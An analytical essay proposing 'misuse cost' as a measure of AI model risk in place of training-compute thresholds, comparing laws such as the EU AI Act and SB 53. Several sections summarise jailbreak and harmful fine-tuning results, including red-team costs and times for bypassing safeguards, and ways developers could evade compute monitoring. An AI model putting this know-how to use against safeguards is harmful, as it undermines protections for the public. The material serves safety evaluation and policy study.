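# Measuring AI model risk by the cost of misuse rather than training compute

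## What is the misuse cost of a model?

The misuse cost of an AI model is the minimum money, time, data and skill that an attacker of a given kind needs to get a specified harmful result with the model's help at a given success rate. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the effort an adversary needs to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of language models lack such a measure, since testers report how often an attack works but not the resources it requires.

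Governments have mostly sorted models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several laws and policies impose extra duties above a set amount of training compute. Misuse cost could replace or supplement this measure. Should either one decide which models governments regulate and which ones developers release?

### How developers make and guard a model

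A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input text into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good answers. The model learns to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant in this stage, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

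The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that a single Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Ten thousand such chips would therefore need about a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than that, and many used considerably less, according to a company statement quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that the count includes reinforcement learning.

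A finished model can still be changed. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of data. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

Who can make such changes depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented machines, and alter it, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Users can reach a hosted model only through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor traffic, close accounts and fix faults. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so an attacker who chooses an open-weight model to avoid being observed loses fairly little capability.

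A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers filter inputs and outputs, ban suspicious accounts, and train models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in a domain, though studies define this differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), requires answers as good as unrestricted access would give. If a model's weights are open, an attacker can also tamper with it, which means altering the model itself to remove safeguards or add abilities.

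Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of on a task. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one leading model, which raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing its weights. The improved set-up also needed only about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. Tokens are the small units of text that models process, and developers usually bill by the token. Good elicitation therefore makes a model both more capable and cheaper to use, including for attackers.

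### A minimum over routes

Write *m* for the model, *h* for the harmful result, *a* for the kind of attacker, *p* for the success rate and *t* for the date. The misuse cost is then

*C*(*m*, *h*, *a*, *p*, *t*) = min over *r* of [ *c*₁(*r*) + *c*₂(*r*) + *c*₃(*r*) ]

where *r* runs over every route that is open to attacker *a* on date *t* and that produces *h* with probability at least *p* with the help of *m*. The first term, *c*₁, is the cost of getting the model to cooperate. The second is the cost of adding abilities that the model lacks, and the third is the cost of carrying out the task. The sum makes sense only if money, time, data and skill all sit on one scale, such as dollars, and finding that scale is a problem of its own.

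*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) gives an early formal version. Its adversary has a copy of a model's weights, tries a set of ways to adapt the model to a harmful task, and keeps the best one. The size of the set roughly represents the adversary's budget. The paper names compute, data and talent as costs a defender might raise. It also considers how much compute the model saves the adversary, which is the amount needed to reach a given performance from an untrained model minus the amount needed from the released one. The same subtraction works for the full definition. If the attacker could get the result for *C*₀ without the model, the model's uplift is the saving *C*₀ − *C*. A model with a very low misuse cost is little cause for alarm if *C*₀ is just as low.

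Because *C* is a minimum, a single low-cost route makes it low, whatever the other routes cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three kinds of jailbreak on an intermediate version of Tulu 3, a small open-weight model, allowing up to ten tries per request. Two never reached a 50% success rate, so their cost is infinite by the paper's convention. The third just reached it, at an average of about 52 trillion FLOP per request, or a sixth of a second on an A100 chip at its rated speed. A tester who tried only the first two would have judged this model very hard to misuse.

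Testers can show that a misuse cost is low much more easily than that it is high. A working attack sets an upper limit on the part of the cost it covers, while a failed search shows only that these testers, using these methods, did not find a working attack. FAR.AI therefore words its best results cautiously. It found no universal jailbreak for two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, but it declined to certify either model as secure.

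The success rate belongs in the definition because an attacker can usually raise it by spending more. Clymer and colleagues draw a "time-cost curve", which relates the time a novice spends on an attempt to the probability that it succeeds. The misuse cost in hours is the time at which the curve reaches the success rate in the definition.

A misuse cost should also be dated, because it can change. The developer of a hosted model can raise it by fixing a weakness in the safeguards, and anyone can lower it by publishing a new weakness. AISI's testers once got past a leading system's safeguards in ten minutes because the weakness they used was already public. The developer of an open-weight model can't reliably raise its misuse cost with a patch, since other people hold copies and can't be forced to install it, but newly published weaknesses still lower the cost.

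### What the attacker pays for

Researchers have measured cooperation more than any other part of misuse cost. The effort needed to get it varies a great deal, even within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies (2025) reported that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one hosted model for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Open weights reduce this effort, because an attacker can easily remove trained refusals and switch off any filters.

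A model that complies with harmful requests may still not be capable enough for the misuse an attacker intends. The attacker then pays to improve it through fine-tuning, distillation from a stronger model, or elicitation and better tools. This cost may be zero for a capable hosted model, but it may be the largest part of the misuse cost for a small open-weight one. For some harms, no realistic amount of spending would make the small model capable enough.

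The rest of the misuse cost is the cost of carrying out the harmful act. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno pictures each harmful outcome as a gate at some height and each attacker as standing on a ladder with some rungs already in place: money, expertise, materials, a distribution network. AI can supply some of the missing rungs. A model can write propaganda but not provide an audience that trusts it, and it can explain uranium enrichment but not provide centrifuges. The definition has to name the attacker because a novice and a well-equipped laboratory will still be missing different things.

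An attacker minimises the total cost, so spending more to get a strong model to cooperate can make sense if it saves more on the steps that follow. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of effort separately. They first measure how long it takes to get requests past the safeguards, then work out how that delay changes an attacker's chance of causing harm.

Money alone would be a poor measure of misuse cost because it leaves out the attacker's skill. FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, a hosted model, at $58 across every domain it tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Those prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took specialists to build. FAR.AI says its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and do not predict a market price. Time alone also leaves out skill. AISI's experts needed over seven hours to find a universal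 jailbreak for a better-defended system, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

Data can also be the main expense. Henderson and colleagues distinguish harmful tasks with scarce examples, where collecting them is the main expense, from tasks with plentiful examples, where most of the expense is compute. An attacker who lacks any one of the four resources may be unable to use a method that requires little of the other three. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, describe a novice actor with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only efforts of more than two weeks as misuse attempts. Such a person is likely to run out of time and know-how before running out of computing power.

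### How it differs from training compute

Training compute is the amount of computation the developer used to train the model. It doesn't depend on who the attacker is or what they want, and later changes to the model's safeguards don't affect it. That stability is part of its appeal to regulators. Heim and Koessler defend its use but call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and they would use it as a first filter, followed by closer tests.

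The misuse cost of a model is what an attacker must spend to misuse it, excluding what the developer has already spent on training. In experiments reported in *Token Buncher* (2025), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, an attack on an existing model took between 1 and 1.83 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Teaching an open model to follow instructions from scratch takes hundreds to thousands of GPU hours, not counting pre-training, which takes far more.

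There is no general reason to expect training compute and misuse cost to move together, so the first, though easier to measure, can't be assumed to stand in for the second. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which lowers misuse cost because the attacker has less to add and less to do. Strong safeguards raise misuse cost, and they depend on what the developer chose to invest in them. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no correlation, with capability accounting for under a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). This comparison used capability rather than training compute, but capability is the main reason people think training compute matters.

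### Two invented models

Suppose a novice has $15,000 and wants a 50% chance of succeeding at a particular online fraud. Achieving that without AI would cost $40,000. Model A is large, hosted and well guarded. Model B is small and open-weight. All figures are invented and include time, data and skill converted into dollars.

| | Model A (hosted) | Model B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
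| Getting the model to cooperate | $20,000 | $200 |
| Adding abilities it lacks | $0 | $3,000 |
| Carrying out the fraud | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| **Misuse cost** | **$25,000** | **$11,200** |

Model A took a hundred times as much compute to train as Model B, but its misuse cost is more than twice as high. Once it complies, Model A is more useful for the fraud. However, this novice can afford to commit the fraud only with Model B, because getting Model A to comply costs too much.

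A different attacker, a different crime or a newly published jailbreak can each reverse this order. If the novice is replaced by a practised jailbreaker who can get Model A to cooperate for $2,000, A's misuse cost falls to $7,000, below B's. If the novice attempts a harder crime, for which B's missing abilities would cost $150,000 to add and the other figures stay the same, B's misuse cost is $158,200 and A's is still $25,000. If the crime is still the fraud but somebody publishes a working jailbreak for Model A, so that cooperation costs the novice $100, A's misuse cost is $5,100 until the developer patches the hole.

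A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover Model A but not Model B in all of these cases. A rule that applied to models with a misuse cost under $15,000 would cover only Model B in the original case, both models if the attacker is an expert or the jailbreak is public, and neither for the harder crime. The drafters of the second rule would have to specify which attacker and which harm to use when measuring the cost, and how often to measure it again.

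## Why do laws use training compute, and where does it fail?

Training compute became a legal test in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the US government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order set the first compute threshold to take effect, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported no known model above 10²⁶ at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators elsewhere have kept using compute thresholds, some of them set at 10²⁶.

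### Thresholds in force and proposed

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more computation than that counts as a systemic risk by default. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to be over the threshold at the end of 2024. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

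In September 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. In his veto message, he asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold, according to the National Law Review. They must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

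New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has enacted a broadly similar law that requires transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

At the federal level there is only a draft, a confidential proposal that Anthropic wrote for Congress. Politico obtained it in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft would set the threshold for frontier systems at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the figure in the state laws.

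| Instrument | Training compute above which duties apply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological sequence models) | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Enacted |
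| Federal draft by Anthropic | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not law; Anthropic has promised changes |

California's figure may soon change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Separately, recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies.

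### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest argument for these thresholds. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls regularly as training compute increases. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it, so a failure would affect more people. Each of these links is a correlation, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

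Its great advantage is that a developer can work it out in advance. The standard estimate is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta could have done that sum before switching on a single chip. It would have known that the model would fall above the European line and below the Californian one.

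Outsiders can also, in principle, verify training compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold usually gets a weaker model. Very large training runs are also expensive, so a developer who can afford one can probably afford a compliance team.

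Heim and Koessler acknowledge that capability tests and direct estimates of risk would be better guides to danger than compute. But these are much harder to carry out, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so they keep compute as a first filter and use evaluations to decide what precautions the developer has to take. California's legislature seems to have reasoned the same way. When the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must favour ones that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. A definition based on misuse cost would be hard to apply early or simply, and hard for outsiders to verify.

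It is worse for a first filter to miss a dangerous model than to flag a harmless one. If it flags a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and the regulator can then clear the model. If it misses a dangerous one, no later stage will correct the error, because later stages examine only flagged models. The most important criticisms are therefore those that show how a capable model can fall below the threshold.

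### Better algorithms

The simplest way a compute threshold fails is that training becomes more efficient. Researchers keep finding architectures, data and training methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, so a fixed number of FLOP corresponds to a more capable model each year. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that compute is expensive, so developers would economise on it even if no law regulated it. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken the link between a given threshold and a given risk, but they expected the change to be gradual enough for regulators to keep up.

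Kaplan's statement of 4 December 2026 suggests that the link between training compute and capability has already weakened considerably. Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under 10²⁶ operations, and some of those advanced the state of the art. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. OpenAI's models may show the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 (reproduced in Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

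Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of the training compute expected from the earlier trend. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and after three years of growth at that pace, new models would have used 64 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The effect of a 10²⁶-operation threshold depends on whether a duty applies to the developer or to the model, and SB 53 has both kinds. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is a frontier developer and must meet the duties for frontier developers. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not need one. A developer that kept every model below 10²⁶ would be entirely exempt from the law, however capable those models were.

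Anthropic's largest models may well be above the line. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's post, notes that the company's statement covers only "most" models and is consistent with higher figures for its top two, Mythos and Fable. Nesov also supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that training methods that became available in 2026 are three times as efficient. A developer using those methods could then match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ FLOP. The inputs are guesses, but the example shows how a model above the line today could have an equally capable successor that isn't above it.

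Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This limits the claim that outsiders can verify the number. A cloud company with usage records still could, but researchers who infer the total from prices, speed and hardware evidently can't do so reliably, and neither could a regulator without access to records.

The obvious response is to change the compute threshold. The European Commission can do this itself, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature. LawAI argues that any threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make quick and regular updates central to the law's design. Whether to raise or lower the threshold is less obvious. Heim and Koessler see efficiency gains as a reason to lower it, since developers now need less compute to reach a dangerous capability. But they would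 raise it if models in that range turned out to be fairly harmless, or if cheaper computing brought in developers who could not bear the regulatory burden.

A model's total also leaves out the compute used for experiments on models that nobody will release, even if those experiments made the finished model so efficient. No adjustment of the number would close this gap. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and much of that research consists of such experiments. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models, which would make the count for any one model less important. LawAI prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures.

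### Building on earlier models

A developer can also save compute by starting from an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who has a model just under a threshold and wants a better one. Training the better model from scratch would cross the threshold. If the developer fine-tunes the old model instead, and the law counts only the original training run, the new model stays under the threshold.

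Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning adds. Pistillo and Villalobos find that it raises a language model's general performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. Its effect on narrow skills can be much larger. They cite Google's Minerva models, which improved markedly at mathematics after fine-tuning on the subject with less than a tenth of the original compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

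Even so, Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. The scaling laws that justify thresholds relate performance only to pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. And since many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, someone would have to recalculate the total each time. As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

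The European and Californian approach looks better now. The preamble to the AI Act counts compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as training compute, and SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, when these stages added little to the total. Today reinforcement learning gives models skills, such as coding, that matter a good deal to an attacker. Kaplan warns that a limit based on pre-training performance would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and a threshold that counted only pre-training compute would have the same effect.

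Neither approach would register an attacker's fine-tuning. At an A100 chip's rated speed, the harmful fine-tuning in the *Token Buncher* experiments took at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one fifty-millionth of 10²⁶. That is enough to undo a model's refusals but too little to change the first seven digits of the training total.

Distillation saves more compute, because the smaller model doesn't repeat the computation that produced the larger one's abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related techniques, in which an existing model guides or jump-starts the training of a new one, reduce training compute by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train from scratch might then take 10²⁵, which is well below SB 53's threshold and right at the European one.

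If a law added the large model's compute to the small model's total, every small model that had learned from a very large one would cross the threshold, including models far too weak to be dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest multiplying the small model's compute by the factor that distillation saves. If that factor is up to ten, a distilled model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as up to 2 × 10²⁶. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. All three methods depend on the regulator knowing that a model was distilled, and a developer who secretly collected answers from a competitor's hosted model would have good reason not to disclose it.

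In model expansion, the developer adds parameters to a trained model and then continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces the training compute needed by 20% to 76%, so a model that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP might need only 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵. Here too, they propose that regulators correct the compute total for the reduction. They concede that all their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, so a law that specified these correction factors would be more precise than the evidence supports.

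### Computation at run time

A trained model gives better answers with more computation at run time, which it can use to reason for longer or to make many attempts and keep the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount at run time can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the usual amount can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

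*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, none of which has any duty tied to run-time computation. Ansari gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can take many passes. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below every general-purpose threshold in the table above.

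This exchange moves part of the cost from the developer to whoever uses the model. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses 1,000 times the computation costs $10, and one that uses a million times the computation costs $10,000. An attacker who needs a handful of very good answers to a hard technical problem could easily pay $10 for each and might pay $10,000, but one who wants to send a million personalised scam messages could afford neither. Training compute therefore understates the model's danger for some crimes but not for others. Misuse cost, by contrast, includes what the attacker pays to run the model.

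Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take run-time computation into account when they apply a threshold. That is hard to do in advance because the amount depends on the user. The developer of an open-weight model can't know how long users will run it, and the same model could exceed the threshold for a rich user but not for a poor one. Ansari instead examines ways to govern the use of models directly, through monitoring, verification and enforcement. Of 20 such mechanisms, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But the favourable ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has limited skill. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and those that work through a commercial platform stop being effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

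### Training spread over many sites

All the methods so far reduce the computation that the law counts. A developer might also hide computation that the law does count. Data centres big enough to train a leading model use so much power that governments could find them from satellite images and electricity records. Rahman asks what it would cost to split the work among many small sites instead.

In an ordinary data centre, the chips constantly exchange results over connections that carry 400 gigabits per second or more. The newer methods that Rahman studies need far less bandwidth, and 100 megabits per second, which many homes have, can be enough. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then compresses its changes and sends them to be averaged with those from other sites. These methods waste computation because the copies drift apart between exchanges and because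 small sites don't have the memory to train a model of the ideal size.

Rahman's simulation assumes a government stricter than any today, one that registers every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, monitors internet traffic and power use, and inspects suspicious buildings. The developer has up to two years, and the costs include only hardware.

| Threshold to evade | Number of sites | Hardware cost | Compute of an efficient run that would give an equally good model |
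|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (a proposed international ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Judging by the last column, evading SB 53 looks pointless. After spending $3.8 billion, the developer would have a model no better than one from an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre. That run would be well below the threshold, so it would be legal in California without any report, and it would be far cheaper. Rahman estimates that splitting up the work roughly triples the cost at 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies that about $10 million of hardware would be enough at a single site. Twice that much compute might need $20 million of hardware.

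Lower thresholds are easier to evade. An extra $20 million or so to avoid detection is a modest sum for a developer determined to avoid the European rules, and many organisations could afford $1.6 million. Costs may also fall, since Rahman's assumptions about larger runs are mostly pessimistic and the technique is still improving. Rahman's recommended countermeasures include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, auditing accounts, and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed. These would help a government enforce a low threshold, but they wouldn't stop a developer from staying below it by using compute more efficiently.

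### The dispute over small developers

If too many capable models fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the natural response is to lower it, and Anthropic's draft bill sets it at 10²⁵. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected within days. He wrote on 17 October that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks said that the cutoff is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models and that compliance costs would give rich laboratories an advantage over small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise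 Costs*.

Kaplan's statement, published four days later, casts doubt on the factor of 100. If most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations, they exceed the proposed line by less than a factor of 10. A line at 10²⁶ would miss most of the models that a leading developer released that year. Sacks's figure may be right for the largest models, but a filter meant to find capable models also has to cover smaller ones.

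The prediction about Silicon Valley is more plausible. By Rahman's figures, about $10 million of hardware can reach 10²⁵ FLOP within two years, and a well-funded start-up can raise that much. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold each year without getting closer to the frontier. Heim and Koessler foresaw this and gave it as one reason to raise a threshold over time.

Supporters of thresholds reply that small developers would be worse off without them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls them the best tool available for reducing the burden of AI regulation. A law with no threshold would have to cover everyone, or else require every developer to test its models to find out whether the law applied. A legislature can also combine compute with a measure of company size. Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations has only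 the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. A federal law could set the line at 10²⁵ and add a similar revenue test. That would answer most of Sacks's objection, but a small company with a dangerous model would also have only the lighter duties.

Some safety advocates were also "viscerally angry" about the draft and argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic said it would revise the text. The advocates' complaint has little to do with compute, since it concerns what the government may do about a model once it has crossed the threshold.

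Lowering the compute threshold would still leave out some models that are easy to misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 would not cover the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable to jailbreaks than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek reported about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model, a third of the European threshold. A legislature could set its threshold that low, but it would then regulate companies with a few million dollars of hardware, and training compute would still not measure how easily each model's safeguards fail.

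## How can money, time and skill be put on one scale?

To compare the misuse costs of two models, a tester needs one unit that covers chips, wages and know-how. Designers of codes, safes and smartcards had to compare attacks that use different resources long before AI developers did, and they have settled on different units.

### Steps, minutes and points

In cryptography, the work factor is the number of computing steps that the best known attack needs. A secret key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker who can only guess needs up to 2ⁿ tries, and half that on average. Each extra bit doubles the work. Whether a work factor is enough depends on the attacker's equipment. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Trying them all would take 26 days for someone who types a guess every five seconds, but less than half a second for a computer that makes a million guesses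 per second.

Few security measures allow such a calculation. For example, an intruder may get into a computer through a programming error, and no formula gives the time it takes to find one. Nor can the effort needed to get past a language model's safeguards be calculated, so testers have to attack them and record the effort.

Safe-makers have long relied on such tests. The US testing company UL rates a safe TL-15 if its door withstands 15 minutes of attack with hand tools and portable power tools, and TL-30 if it withstands 30 minutes. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe. Other classes add cutting torches and explosives. UL fixes the equipment, employs skilled testers and measures only time. The European standard EN 1143-1 combines time and equipment into a single number. It multiplies each minute of work by a coefficient for the power of the tool, then adds a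 fixed amount for each tool.

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, evaluators rate an attack by its "attack potential", a sum of points for time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the general version with one for smartcards, in which evaluators give separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it, then add the two. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) explains that repeating an attack may be far easier once somebody has put a script on the internet.

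Suppose several experts spend more than four months finding a weakness in a card. They use public documents, fewer than ten cards and standard equipment, which means equipment costing less than €10,000. They then write a program that lets an untrained person repeat the attack within a day.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) |
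| Expertise | 7 (several experts) | 0 (none) |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Access | 0 (under ten cards) | 0 (under ten cards) |
| Equipment | 1 (standard) | 2 (standard) |
| **Total** | **14** | **5** |

The score is 19. A card earns no rating if an attack on it scores 15 or less. A score of 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with "Basic" potential, 21 to 24 "Enhanced-Basic", 25 to 30 "Moderate", and 31 or more "High". This card gets the lowest rating, "Basic", despite the months of expert work, because anyone can now repeat the attack. If every repetition also took several experts more than four months, the second column would add up to 18 and the total to 32, in the "High" band.

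A rating also limits which attacks evaluators look for. According to the Swedish agency FMV, evaluators testing a product for resistance to attackers with Basic potential don't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more.

The scale is roughly logarithmic, so the points can't be read as amounts of money. Going from under a day to over four months multiplies the time by at least 120 but adds only five points for finding an attack. Adding points therefore amounts to multiplying efforts. This suits time and expertise, since a wage bill is hours multiplied by an hourly rate, but it suits equipment less well, because an attacker buys equipment once, however long the work takes.

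The method also handles attacks with several steps badly, because the effort each step takes adds up rather than multiplies. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the secure area of a phone chip that combined four weaknesses, each worth six to eight points to find. Any one of them alone would be too easy to find for the chip to earn a rating. Together they total 24 to 32 points, which falls anywhere from Enhanced-Basic to High. O'Donoghue says the method doesn't really consider multi-part attacks, and lists AI agents as a new topic in rating the time an attacker needs.

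### Success against computation

For language models, the most developed proposal is to count the attacker's computation. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) measured the attacker's budget as the total FLOP needed to produce a jailbreak, which doesn't depend on hardware. Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a full method. They estimate that a model with *N* parameters uses about 2*NL* FLOP to process *L* tokens, and add up the computation for the target model, any other model that helps the attacker, and an automated judge that classifies each answer as harmful or not.

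Suppose a tester tries an attack on *n* harmful requests and allows up to *k* tries at each. The paper's main quantities, in slightly simplified notation, are

*R*(*k*) = (number of requests on which the attack succeeds within *k* tries) / *n*

*F*(*k*) = (total FLOP spent on all requests within *k* tries, stopping at the first success on each) / *n*

*F*₅₀ = *F*(*k*) at the smallest *k* for which *R*(*k*) ≥ 0.5

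The paper calls *R* the empirical risk, but *R* is a success rate and does not measure how much harm an answer could do. Plotting *R* against *F* as *k* increases gives the risk-compute curve. Suppose an attack is tried on four requests, uses 10 trillion FLOP per try, and succeeds on one request at the first try and on another at the second. Then *R*(2) is 0.5 and *F*₅₀ is (10 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 17.5 trillion FLOP.

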